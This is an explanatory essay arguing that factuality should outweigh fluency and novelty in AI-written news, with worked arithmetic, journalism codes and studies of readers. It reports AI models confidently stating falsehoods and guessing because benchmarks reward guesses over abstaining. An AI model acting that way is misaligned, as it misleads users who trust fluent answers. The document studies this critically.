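# Factual errors in machine-generated text: how much harm they do, and whether factuality should outweigh fluency and novelty

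## What factuality, fluency and novelty mean, and the argument for ranking them

Factuality is the degree to which the statements in a text are true of the world. It is one of several qualities by which researchers judge AI-written text. Most systems that write such text are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word. The public encounters them mainly as AI assistants, which are chatbots and search features that answer questions in prose. An assistant's answer can be true but clumsy, fluent but false, or true and fluent but useless because the reader already knew it. Anyone who builds, buys or tests such a system has to decide how much each fault matters.

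One position is that false statements do more harm than dull or clumsy writing. On this view, factuality should count for more than either fluency (how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is) or novelty (how much it offers that is new). The position concerns news and information, since a short story is no worse for describing events that never happened.

### The qualities, one at a time

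Imagine a town called Elmsworth, whose council has put out a press release. An AI system turns the release into a news paragraph:

> Elmsworth council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge to lorries from 1 March. In November engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's supports. Lorries will take the ring road, which adds four miles to the trip.

Suppose every statement is true, the press release supports them all, the wording is the system's own, and the readers have heard none of it before. Small changes can then remove these qualities one at a time.

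| Change | What fails |
|---|---|
| The press release had the vote wrong (it was 6 to 3), and the paragraph repeats "7 to 2" | Factuality |
| The paragraph adds that the bridge opened in 1931, which is true but absent from the press release | Faithfulness |
| "Council of Elmsworth on Tuesday it voted, 7 against 2, for closing to lorries of bridge the Mill Lane", and so on, with the facts intact | Fluency |
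| Every reader heard the same facts on local radio that morning | Novelty of information |
| The paragraph copies the press release word for word | Novelty of wording |
| "Elmsworth council voted on Tuesday on a matter concerning a bridge." | Informativeness |

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its source material supports, whether or not the source is true. It differs from factuality, as the top two rows show, though people often confuse the two. In *Fact-Enhanced Synthetic News Generation*, for example, Shu, Li and colleagues (2020) built a program that expands a short news claim into an article, partly to learn what machine-written disinformation might look like. They measured "consistency" by the share of articles that agreed with the claim. If the claim is false, an article that repeats the falsehood and builds on it still counts as consistent.

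Informativeness is how much checkable content a text gives its reader. Its row in the table does not fully separate it from novelty, since a text with less content also has less room for anything new. Shu and colleagues called a lack of such content "factual scarcity" and distinguished it from factual inconsistency. They measured richness by counting the different people, places and organisations named in an article, which counts names whether or not they belong there.

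Novelty can mean new information or new wording, and the two matter to different people. A news reader mostly wants new information. New wording matters more to a publisher worried about copying, or to a reader tired of stock phrases. Seeking new information can also conflict with factuality, because making something up is the easiest way to tell readers something they have never heard.

Factual precision is the share of a text's checkable claims that are correct. By one way of counting, the Elmsworth paragraph makes eight: the day of the vote, the count, the closure to lorries, the starting date, the cracks in two supports, the month of their discovery, the detour and its length. One mistake lowers precision to 7/8, or 87.5%. The figure is the same whether the paragraph gives the detour as five miles or says the bridge is closed to everything except lorries, though the second mistake would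 send the heaviest vehicles over cracked supports. Precision doesn't measure severity, meaning how badly a particular error could mislead or hurt someone. It also doesn't measure how much a text tells its reader. The vague sentence at the bottom of the table contains perhaps two claims, both true, so its precision is 100%. An assistant that declines to answer, which researchers call abstention, makes no false claims but gives its user no information.

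### Fluent and wrong: a measurement from 2020

Like the invented paragraphs, the output of a real system can have one of these qualities and lack another. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BART to read reports of randomised trials on a clinical question and write a short conclusion, as medical reviewers do by hand. The model learned from 3,619 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that sums up medical evidence. Five variants of it then summarised the trials behind 100 further reviews, and a doctor hired by the team marked all 500 summaries without knowing which variant had produced which. The doctor marked fluency by whether a summary was understandable, coherent and free of self-contradiction, and factuality by whether it agreed with the Cochrane review's conclusions.

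The doctor gave 88 to 97 of each variant's 100 summaries a good mark for fluency (above 3 out of 5), but only 34 to 54 a good mark for factuality. The variant with the most fluent summaries, 97, also had the fewest factual ones, 34. When the researchers trained that variant on input with tags around the key findings and the descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes, the factual count rose to 54 and the fluent count fell only from 97 to 96.

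The size of the gap between fluency and factuality is less certain. A second doctor, who was one of the paper's authors, marked a small subset blind, and in one batch of ten reviews his factuality marks were 1.62 points higher on average. The most common disagreement was over reviews that found little reliable evidence but hinted at a benefit, because it was unclear how far a summary agreed with such a review if it mentioned only the lack of evidence. Over all 20 reviews the second doctor marked, the untagged and tagged variants averaged 3.35 and 3.70 for factuality, while the hired doctor's fluency averages were between 4.47 and 4.64. So the gap is probably smaller with a more lenient marker, but it remains. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so the counts don't show how often current assistants make errors.

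### Why some weighting is unavoidable

An evaluator could report each quality separately, without ranking them. In *OPENLGAUGE*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) built an automatic judge out of several language models that marks one quality at a time, points to each faulty passage and grades the fault from 1 to 5. Language models that act as judges tend to mix the qualities up, so the researchers wrote instructions that restrict them to one. They also treated "coherence" in a dialogue and "coherence" in a summary as two different qualities.

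To decide which of two systems to release, or which of two drafts to print, a company or an editor has to combine the separate marks for factuality, fluency and novelty into one ranking. This is usually done with a weighted sum, a single score in which a high mark on one quality can make up for a low mark on another. Suppose draft A gets 9 out of 10 for factuality and 5 each for fluency and novelty, while draft B gets 5 for factuality and 9 for each of the others. With equal weights, A scores 6.3 and B scores 7.7. If factuality carries 70% of the weight and the other two share the rest, A scores 7.8 and B scores 6.2. At 50%, they tie. Choosing equal weights is therefore also a judgement about how much factuality matters, and in this example it favours the draft with more errors.

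Training a model makes the choice harder to dodge, because the standard method is to adjust the model until a single number, the loss, gets as small as possible. Shu and colleagues wanted two things from their news generator, so they added two losses together:

L = L_CLL + λ · L_MLL

The first term, L_CLL, is large when the model poorly predicts the words of real news articles from a claim and some related facts. Lowering it pushes the output towards natural news prose. The second, L_MLL, is large when another part of the program cannot recover hidden words of the original claim from the generated article. Lowering it keeps the article on its subject. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At λ = 0 the second term has no effect, and leaving λ out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1. The team tuned λ on articles held back from training.

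Evaluators can also set the weight of factuality without noticing. ROUGE, a common automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with a human one. In the medical experiment, the five variants nearly tied on one version of ROUGE, scoring between 0.263 and 0.268, while their factual counts ranged from 34 to 54. Wallace and colleagues found no significant correlation between ROUGE and the doctor's factuality marks. A developer who chose among the variants by ROUGE would have given factuality almost no weight. Such scores are appealing partly because they are cheap, whereas the doctors' marks for 100 reviews cost the team nearly $2,000.

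Instead of using a sum, an evaluator can set a factuality threshold, a minimum level below which they reject a text whatever its other merits. This is also a decision about priority, and a severe one. Under either method, the right setting depends on how much harm a false claim does when someone believes it, compared with how much good a true one does.

### Accuracy and speed in journalism

Journalists have long argued about a similar question. Their codes of ethics usually weigh accuracy against speed, and mostly favor accuracy. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the news agency's handbook for its staff, puts this most bluntly: "Accuracy always comes first. It's better to be late than wrong." The BBC added the statement that "accuracy is more important than speed" to its guidelines in 2005, according to *New BBC Editorial Guidelines*, a note by the law firm CMS. The BBC drew partly on the lessons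 of the Hutton inquiry, which examined the death of David Kelly, the source of a disputed BBC report about intelligence on Iraqi weapons.

The best-known journalism ethics code in the United States belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). In the 2014 version, reproduced in SPJ's *Code* (2024), the society asks journalists to remember that "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". The society rewrote the code in 2026 with AI in mind. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) quotes the August draft: "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". The draft's next sentence makes journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use. The committee deliberately left out the term "AI" so that the text would not become dated. Members approved the revised code in October with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its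 Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

The codes' rule against haste comes close to establishing the argument's conclusion, although speed is not itself fluency or novelty. Speed is valuable in news largely because the first outlet with a story has something its readers have not seen, so the rule ranks factuality above novelty of information. Reuters is more direct about wording. Its journalists may correct a grammatical slip in a quotation but may not reword a whole phrase to make a speaker sound better, which puts accuracy above fluency. They are also to be wary of vivid words such as "flood" for a modest number of immigrants or "surge" for a modest rise in a share price, which puts accuracy above striking language.

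Exceptions in journalism suggest that accuracy should carry heavy weight but not absolute priority. The trade magazine Broadcast reported, in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, that the BBC's 2025 guidelines put impartiality ahead of accuracy. Reuters allows its journalists, in exceptional circumstances, to report an unverified rumour if it is moving a market violently. National emergencies are a harder case, because people can also die when a warning arrives late. In *Speed vs Accuracy in Time of Crisis*, Saisho asked how far public broadcasters may let accuracy give way to speed in such emergencies.

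The codes are also limited evidence. They record what a profession believes it owes the public, and the SPJ's is voluntary. The public seems to agree with them on accuracy. In a 2025 survey cited in Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*, more Americans said that the people they get news from should definitely report the news accurately than said so about anything else on the list. But neither the codes nor the survey measures how much harm an error does. The codes are also meant for text that a reporter or editor takes responsibility for before publication, whereas an AI assistant's answer usually goes to the user with nobody in between.

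### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case for ranking factuality above the other two qualities runs as follows.

1. AI systems make factual errors often enough to matter.
2. Readers often miss these errors.
3. Fluency and novelty do not make up for an error, and they may enlarge its effect.
4. The harm of an error exceeds the benefit of better style.

Therefore factuality should weigh more than fluency or novelty in judging AI-written news and information.

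The first, second and fourth premises each contain one factor of the expected harm, which is roughly how often a text contains an error, times how often the reader fails to notice it, times the damage a believed error does. If systems almost never made errors, or if readers caught nearly all of them, the expected harm would be small however much damage a single error did.

Audits provide evidence about the first premise. An auditor asks AI assistants already in use a set of questions and counts the wrong answers. The resulting error rate applies to those questions, which may be harder or more newsworthy than the ones people usually ask. Whether errors occur "often enough to matter" also depends on the subject, because a rate that is tolerable for film trivia may be alarming for drug doses.

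The best evidence for the second premise comes from experiments in which people read true and false statements and then report which ones they believe. The medical study supplies a small, accidental example. Wallace and colleagues tried out three candidates with medical training and chose one, a doctor, to mark the summaries. The two they rejected gave uniformly high marks, even to summaries that blatantly contradicted the Cochrane conclusions they were supposed to be compared with. That is only two people, and they may simply have been careless, but many readers are careless too.

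The third premise makes two claims. The first, that good prose does not repair a false statement, is close to obvious for anyone reading to find something out, such as a vote count. The second, that style makes the error worse, is bolder and needs experiments that vary a statement's wording but not its content. For novelty, it also needs studies of how true and false stories spread, since people may pass on false ones because they are more surprising. Style could instead reduce the harm, since clear prose may make a mistake easier to spot. If fluency does make statements more believable, it presumably does so for true ones as well. Fluency would then be an advantage in a true text but a drawback in a false one. A plain weighted sum cannot represent this difference, because it adds the same points for fluency in both cases.

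The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because it compares things that have no common unit. Surveys and case reports can show how much trust, money and reputation people have lost through errors, and studies of exposure can show how many people false statements reach. Hardly anyone has measured the harm done by tedious writing. The harm from errors is also uneven. Most errors resemble the wrong mileage in the Elmsworth story and a few resemble the lorries on the bridge, so an average can mislead in either direction. A system pushed hard towards factuality may also say less, or decline questions it could have answered correctly. Experiments on the models can measure how much fluency and informativeness are lost this way.

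## Theory: how the cost of an error sets the weight

Suppose a reader gains an amount b from every true claim they believe and loses an amount h from every false one. Suppose also, for now, that they believe everything they read and that all errors are equally bad. If a share p of a text's claims is true, the average claim is worth

p · b − (1 − p) · h

This is above zero, meaning the text helps its readers on balance, only when its factual precision p is greater than h/(b + h). If p is lower, they would be better off without the text.

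The break-even point depends only on the ratio h/b, which is the harm from believing one false claim divided by the benefit from believing one true claim. The break-even point is 50% at a ratio of 1, 75% at 3, 90% at 9, and 99% at 99. A text that is 80% correct is therefore worth reading at a ratio of 3 but worth avoiding at a ratio of 9.

The formula also applies to single claims. Say a writer is certain of 19 claims and only 60% sure of one more. At a ratio of 3, the doubtful claim has an expected value of 0.6b − 0.4 × 3b = −0.6b. The writer should leave it out, even though the text as a whole would still be far above break-even if it were included.

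### Estimating the ratio

In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst derives the same formula for deciding what to believe, and he argues that the ratio of h to b must be above 1. If a true belief gained more than a false one lost, someone waiting for a coin to land should believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails, because one of those beliefs is bound to be true. Likewise, if h were smaller than b, a newspaper could serve its readers by reporting both that the Mill Lane bridge will close to lorries and that it will stay open to them. That is absurd, so h must be larger than b and the break-even point must be above 50%, though the argument doesn't show how far above.

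Doctors can get a more exact figure by asking how high a patient's risk must be before they would do a biopsy. Many can answer that, though few can say directly how many times worse it is to miss a cancer than to do an unnecessary biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor does a biopsy when the risk is above 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an editor who prints a claim only when at least 90% sure of it treats a false claim as nine times as harmful as a true one is useful.

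Asking for a threshold is popular partly because it avoids measuring gains and losses, which is very hard. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, credits the underlying formula to the American philosopher Peirce and describes its gains and losses as impossible to measure in most applications. But the threshold an editor gives reflects the editor's attitude to risk, which may be far out of line with how much errors harm readers.

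### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The people who build tests for language models have mostly set the penalty for an error at zero, probably without meaning to. A typical benchmark, a standard set of test questions, gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models still "hallucinate", or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

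They compare the models to students in an exam. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score however small the chance. If two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher. Developers use these scores to choose their data, their training methods and the models they release, so over time they select for guessing.

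Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn and may appear only once in its training text, so the model has plenty to guess about. The researchers calculated that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to decline such questions. OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. But when Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

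The team also checked how ten influential benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. In the tenth, WildBench, language models mark replies to real users' requests out of 10. Under its marking instructions, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, whereas a fair answer containing invented facts can get a 5 or 6.

This survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes, since the researchers did not train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results. Work on training does support them, though. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with right-or-wrong rewards often become worse at judging their own confidence and give more incorrect answers in other subjects. Its alternative makes the model state how confident it is, then adds a penalty based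 on the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for tests, which is to print the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose confidence is c then expects

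c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is zero when c equals t and positive when c is higher, so answering pays only above the stated confidence. It is the break-even formula again, with b = 1 and h = t/(1 − t). The penalty is the error cost ratio and t is the break-even point. A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a target of 75% a penalty of 3, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9.

A later version of the work, published in Nature, shows how much the penalty can matter. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Under right-or-wrong grading, o4-mini scores higher, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it once the penalty for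 an error exceeds about a twelfth of the credit for a correct answer.

The researchers then tried to reduce hallucinations in four larger models by having each model answer every question twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% correct to 61%, so it would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With one point off for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, followed the same pattern. Stating the penalty in the question did not by itself make the models cautious enough. Without the double-answer method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

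Kalai and colleagues do not say which penalty is right, because they consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, which depends on the question, the application and the users. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided that the question states them. That may be enough for a test, but someone deciding what to publish has to choose a figure.

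### Two drafts, scored and then counted

Suppose an editor is choosing between two AI-written drafts of a news story and has scored each quality from 0 to 1.

| | Factuality | Fluency | Novelty | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Draft B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Equal weights again favour the draft with more errors. If fluency and novelty split the remaining weight equally, the draft with fewer errors ranks higher once factuality's weight passes about 0.52. An editor who feels that factuality is "about half" of what matters could therefore print either draft.

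Counting claims gives a firmer basis. Suppose each draft makes 20 claims and the factuality score is the share that are correct. A has 14 true claims and 6 errors, while B has 19 true claims and 1 error. At an error cost ratio of 3, and in units of b, A is worth 14 − 3 × 6 = −4 and B is worth 19 − 3 × 1 = +16. A's readers would be better off with no article, even though A scored 0.79 out of 1 under the weights that favoured factuality.

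This count slightly undervalues A relative to B, because readers gain less from true claims they already knew. If the novelty score is the share of claims that are new to the readers, and all the errors are new to them, A contains 12 new truths with its 6 errors, and B contains 9 with its 1 error.

| Error cost ratio | A, counting all true claims | B, counting all true claims | A, counting only new ones | B, counting only new ones |
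|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | −4 | 16 | −6 | 6 |
| 9 | −40 | 10 | −42 | 0 |

Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing medical tests this way, over the whole range of reasonable thresholds, because doctors and patients differ in what they fear. Such disagreement hardly matters here. When only new truths count, draft A is better only if the ratio is below 0.6, so B is the better draft if Dorst is right that the ratio is above 1.

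The same arithmetic turns the ratio of an error's harm to a new truth's value into a weight. Correcting one error removes a harm of h and adds a new truth worth b, so it is worth b + h. Replacing a stale truth with a new one is worth only b. Each change raises the relevant score by 1/20, so factuality should weigh 1 + h/b times as much as novelty. At a ratio of 3, it should weigh four times as much. Weights of 0.6 for factuality and 0.2 for novelty imply a ratio of 2. Equal weights imply a ratio of 0, which means that false claims do no harm, though probably few people who choose equal weights believe that.

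Errors rarely do equal harm, though the calculation so far assumes they do. If A's six errors are trivial and each does 0.5b of harm, A is worth 14 − 3 = 11. If B's one error sends lorries over a cracked bridge and does 20b of harm, B is worth 19 − 20 = −1. So the editor also needs some idea of how much harm each error would do.

### What makes an error harmful

The expected harm of a false claim is roughly the number of readers it reaches, times the chance that a reader believes it, times the chance that a believer acts on it, times the severity of the result. The number of readers depends on how long the claim stays up before someone corrects it.

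A local news page might wrongly say that a vaccination clinic is open on Saturdays. Suppose the page has 1,000 new readers a day, 60% of them believe the claim, and 2% of those who believe it waste an hour on a trip there. If the error stays up for five days, the expected harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 1 = 60 hours. Correcting it after one day would cut the harm to 12 hours. If the page instead gave the wrong year for the clinic's opening, the same number of people might believe it, but almost nobody would act on it.

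Professional fact-checkers use similar reasoning to decide which false claims to tackle first. For *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries. All of them prioritised claims that could lead to physical harm, such as rumours that provoke attacks or put people off vaccines. One in South Africa described judging both how widespread a claim is and how badly it could hurt each person who acts on it, since with enough people "even a small harm can get amplified". The researchers then built a framework for comparing claims, with dimensions that include likelihood of spread, believability and actionability.

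The interviews also suggest that the multiplication is too simple in some ways. False claims can support one another. A Ukrainian fact-checker gave the example of a doctored photo of the boxer Mike Tyson in a shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem, which might be a harmless joke on its own but adds to a larger story. The harm of a claim also varies by place. An Indian fact-checker explained that vaccine hesitancy was a smaller problem in India because more people wanted the vaccine than could get it. Few of the fact-checkers had a systematic way to estimate harm. Their experience is also mostly with rumours that someone wants to spread, whereas many AI errors are isolated mistakes that nobody is promoting.

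### Why the qualities multiply

Style affects some of these factors. If fluent wording makes readers more likely to believe a claim and novelty brings it more readers, the two qualities multiply whatever good or harm the claims do, and the value of a text looks more like this:

readers × chance of belief × (b × true claims − h × false claims)

At a ratio of 3, the bracket is −4 for draft A and +16 for draft B. Suppose better prose raises the chance of belief from 50% to 100%. For each reader, B's value rises from 8 to 16, and A's falls from −2 to −4. If A's surprising content then doubles its readership, the total harm doubles. Fluency and reach therefore increase the value of a text above the break-even point, make no difference to one exactly at it, and reduce the value of one below it, so no fixed positive weight can represent their effect.

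Specialists in multi-criteria decisions, which are choices between options that differ in several ways, have long known about this kind of problem. Morton and Fasolo point out in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* that in a weighted sum, the value of one criterion cannot depend on the level of another. They cite earlier work, including a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, for the conditions under which a sum is valid. One condition is that when two options differ on only some criteria, a person's preference between them must not depend on the levels of the criteria on which they are equal. Fluency does not meet this condition, because most people would want a true safety notice to be well written but would prefer a false one to be too garbled to follow.

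Readers may also catch some errors. Suppose they believe 90% of the true claims in draft A and only half of the false ones. At a ratio of 3, A is then worth 0.9 × 14 − 0.5 × 6 × 3 = 3.6, so it does more good than harm. The break-even point drops from 75% to 62.5%. If clear prose helps readers spot mistakes, it could turn a harmful text into a useful one. Fluency makes a text like A worse only if the harm from greater belief in its false claims exceeds the benefit from greater belief in its true ones.

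### Four ways to combine the scores

We can compare the possible rules by adding a text C, in which every claim is false, the prose is perfect and everything is new to the reader. It scores 0 for factuality and 1 for each of the other qualities.

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Product of the three scores | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0 |
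| Factuality threshold of 0.75, then the average of fluency and novelty | rejected | 0.65 | rejected |
| Strict priority for factuality | second | first | third |

C is entirely wrong, but the weighted sum still gives it 0.40 because it is attractive. Raising factuality's weight to 0.9 would only reduce that score to 0.10. A sum is less misleading when every candidate is well above the break-even point. Better prose is then always an improvement, and fixed weights are a tolerable approximation if the candidates are not too different.

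Multiplying the scores correctly gives C zero, but it ranks A above B, because halving novelty lowers the product as much as halving factuality. The product also can't be negative, so it can't show that A is worse than no article. An evaluator can fix both problems by replacing the factuality score with the net count of claims at a ratio of 3. If fluency and novelty stand in for belief and reach, A then gets −4 × 0.95 × 0.90 = −3.4, B gets 16 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 6.4, and C gets −60. The signs of these results are more meaningful than their sizes, because a fluency score of 0.95 is not a 95% chance of belief.

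With a factuality threshold, the editor rejects A and C and can judge the remaining drafts on style. The break-even formula sets the threshold at 0.75 when the ratio is 3. The method is crude near the threshold, because a single error in a text of 20 claims changes precision by 0.05. Padding can also lift a draft over the threshold. Adding ten obvious truths to draft A, such as that Elmsworth has a council, raises its precision to 24 out of 30, or 80%, with all six errors still there. An evaluator can guard against this by counting only informative claims, and can reject any text with a severe error whatever its precision.

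Under strict priority, the editor compares factuality first and considers the other qualities only to break a tie. A useful article with one trivial date wrong then loses to "Elmsworth council voted on Tuesday on a matter concerning a bridge", since that sentence has no errors. Strict priority amounts to an infinite error cost ratio. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. A system facing such a penalty should decline any question about which it has the slightest doubt, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

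For news, a threshold at the break-even point is the best starting place, but factuality must still count above that threshold. Otherwise a lively draft that is 76% correct would rank above a plain one that is 99% correct.

### Making the scales comparable

Any rule that uses weights also depends on how the evaluator defines the scales. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. If factuality has a weight of 0.6 and fluency 0.2, a gain of 0.03 in fluency makes up for a loss of 0.01 in factuality. It is hard to judge whether that is fair, because nobody knows what 0.03 of fluency is. Factuality and novelty at least have a common unit if the evaluator scores both as shares of claims.

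Stretching a scale can reverse a decision. Suppose the editor notices that no draft ever scores below 0.70 for factuality and redraws the scale so that 0.70 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. A's factuality score is now 0 and B's is 0.83. With equal weights, A gets 0.62 and B gets 0.71, so B wins, though equal weights favoured A on the old scale. To keep the old trade-offs, the editor would have to cut factuality's weight relative to the others to 30% of what it was, because the new scale covers only 30% of the old range.

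People don't seem to make this adjustment unprompted. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments on several ways of asking people for weights. When people rated the importance of each quality directly, their weights did not change with the range of the options, although the theory says they should. A weight of 0.6 therefore can't be taken from a survey in which users call factuality "60% of what matters". A better approach, which decision analysts call swing weighting, is to describe the worst and best drafts likely to arise and ask how much an improvement from the worst factuality to the best would be worth, compared with the same improvement in fluency.

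### Fiction and brainstorming

The argument leaves fiction aside, and Kalai and colleagues make the same exception for models that write fiction on request. The error cost ratio for fiction is close to zero, and so is the break-even point. In brainstorming, a bad idea mostly wastes the time it takes to dismiss it. If that loss is a twentieth of the value of a good idea, the break-even point is 1/21 (about 4.8%), so a list in which 5% of the ideas are good is just worth reading.

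The way someone asks a question can also change the ratio. Dorst imagines a lottery in which Steve has 5 of the 1,000 tickets and everyone else has one. Most people asked who will win would say they have no idea, but if asked for their best guess, they might well name Steve, although his chance is only 0.5%. Dorst's explanation is that asking for a best guess lowers the penalty for being wrong to no more than 1/199 of the gain from being right. A user who asks an AI assistant for its wildest guess lowers the penalty in the same way.

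But the ratio can be low for most of a text and high for some claims in it. If an assistant suggesting slogans for a charity invents a figure for child poverty, the charity may print it on a leaflet, and readers will not know that it came from a brainstorm.

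## Experiments with readers: how style affects belief in false statements

Researchers can measure how often readers believe false claims by giving them text with known errors and recording whether they notice the errors. They can also vary the style to see whether good or confident prose makes the errors harder to catch.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some of the texts cautious or assertive, and others simple or complex. Paid online workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each of 1,500 texts contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves. The figures below leave out texts in which the model refused to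 answer.

| Style | Texts with a factual error, according to the workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers missed errors in every style, and their counts wrongly made the cautious texts look less accurate than the assertive ones. They found errors about three times as often in the cautious texts as in the assertive ones, while the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious texts.

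The percentages rest on only about 60 texts per style, and the researchers admit that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since the cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. This probably explains their lower error rate, but it doesn't explain why the workers saw more errors in them.

The workers' general impression of a text also seems to have affected how they judged its facts. To check that the workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes paired a text with a request it was not written for. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the facts had not changed.

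A separate group gave the texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. These scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In an earlier round with 900 texts, refusing a request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, presumably in part because the workers had not noticed most of them. Almost none of the texts contained bad grammar, so the study could not compare factuality with fluency directly.

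### Wrong answers against clumsy ones

To compare the effects of different faults, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of its answers to 40 general questions, deliberately varying the length, the grammar, and the number and seriousness of factual errors. Some of the major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

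Then 377 online workers chose between pairs of answers. Twenty "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs, and GPT-4 also acted as a judge. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Ratings start at 1,000, and a 100-point lead means an answer should win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

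| Answer | Online workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Short and correct | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Long, correct, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The online workers rated the badly wrong answers as highly as the ungrammatical ones and higher than the short correct ones. On these ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. But on the experts' ratings, an ungrammatical but correct answer would beat a badly wrong one about 78% of the time. The experts were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, so they probably did better because they read more carefully.

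*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), an older pilot study, found something similar in machine translation. It showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation. The fourth machine translation was clumsy for one group, fluent but wrong in meaning for another, and good for the rest. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 after the fluent but wrong one, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

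The pilot used only one example of each fault, and the researchers didn't check whether readers realized from the human version that the machine's was wrong. The clumsy passage was also so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, so it is reasonable to lose trust in a system that produces such text.

Current models rarely write bad English, so newer studies tend to vary polish, explanation or confidence instead. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts written by people with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to prefer the polished versions, especially for clarity and excitement, even though most of them expressed negative views of AI writing. They disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy. The experiment did not test whether polish makes mistakes harder to notice.

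### Ease, repetition and correction

Psychologists suggest that style might affect belief because people seem to treat the ease with which they take in a statement as a sign that it is true. Repetition is the best-studied source of this ease. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies, Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by roughly half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

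There is less evidence that ease of reading alone affects belief. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance. Legible print is very different from a fluent paragraph, though, and most of this research used short trivia statements without any argument.

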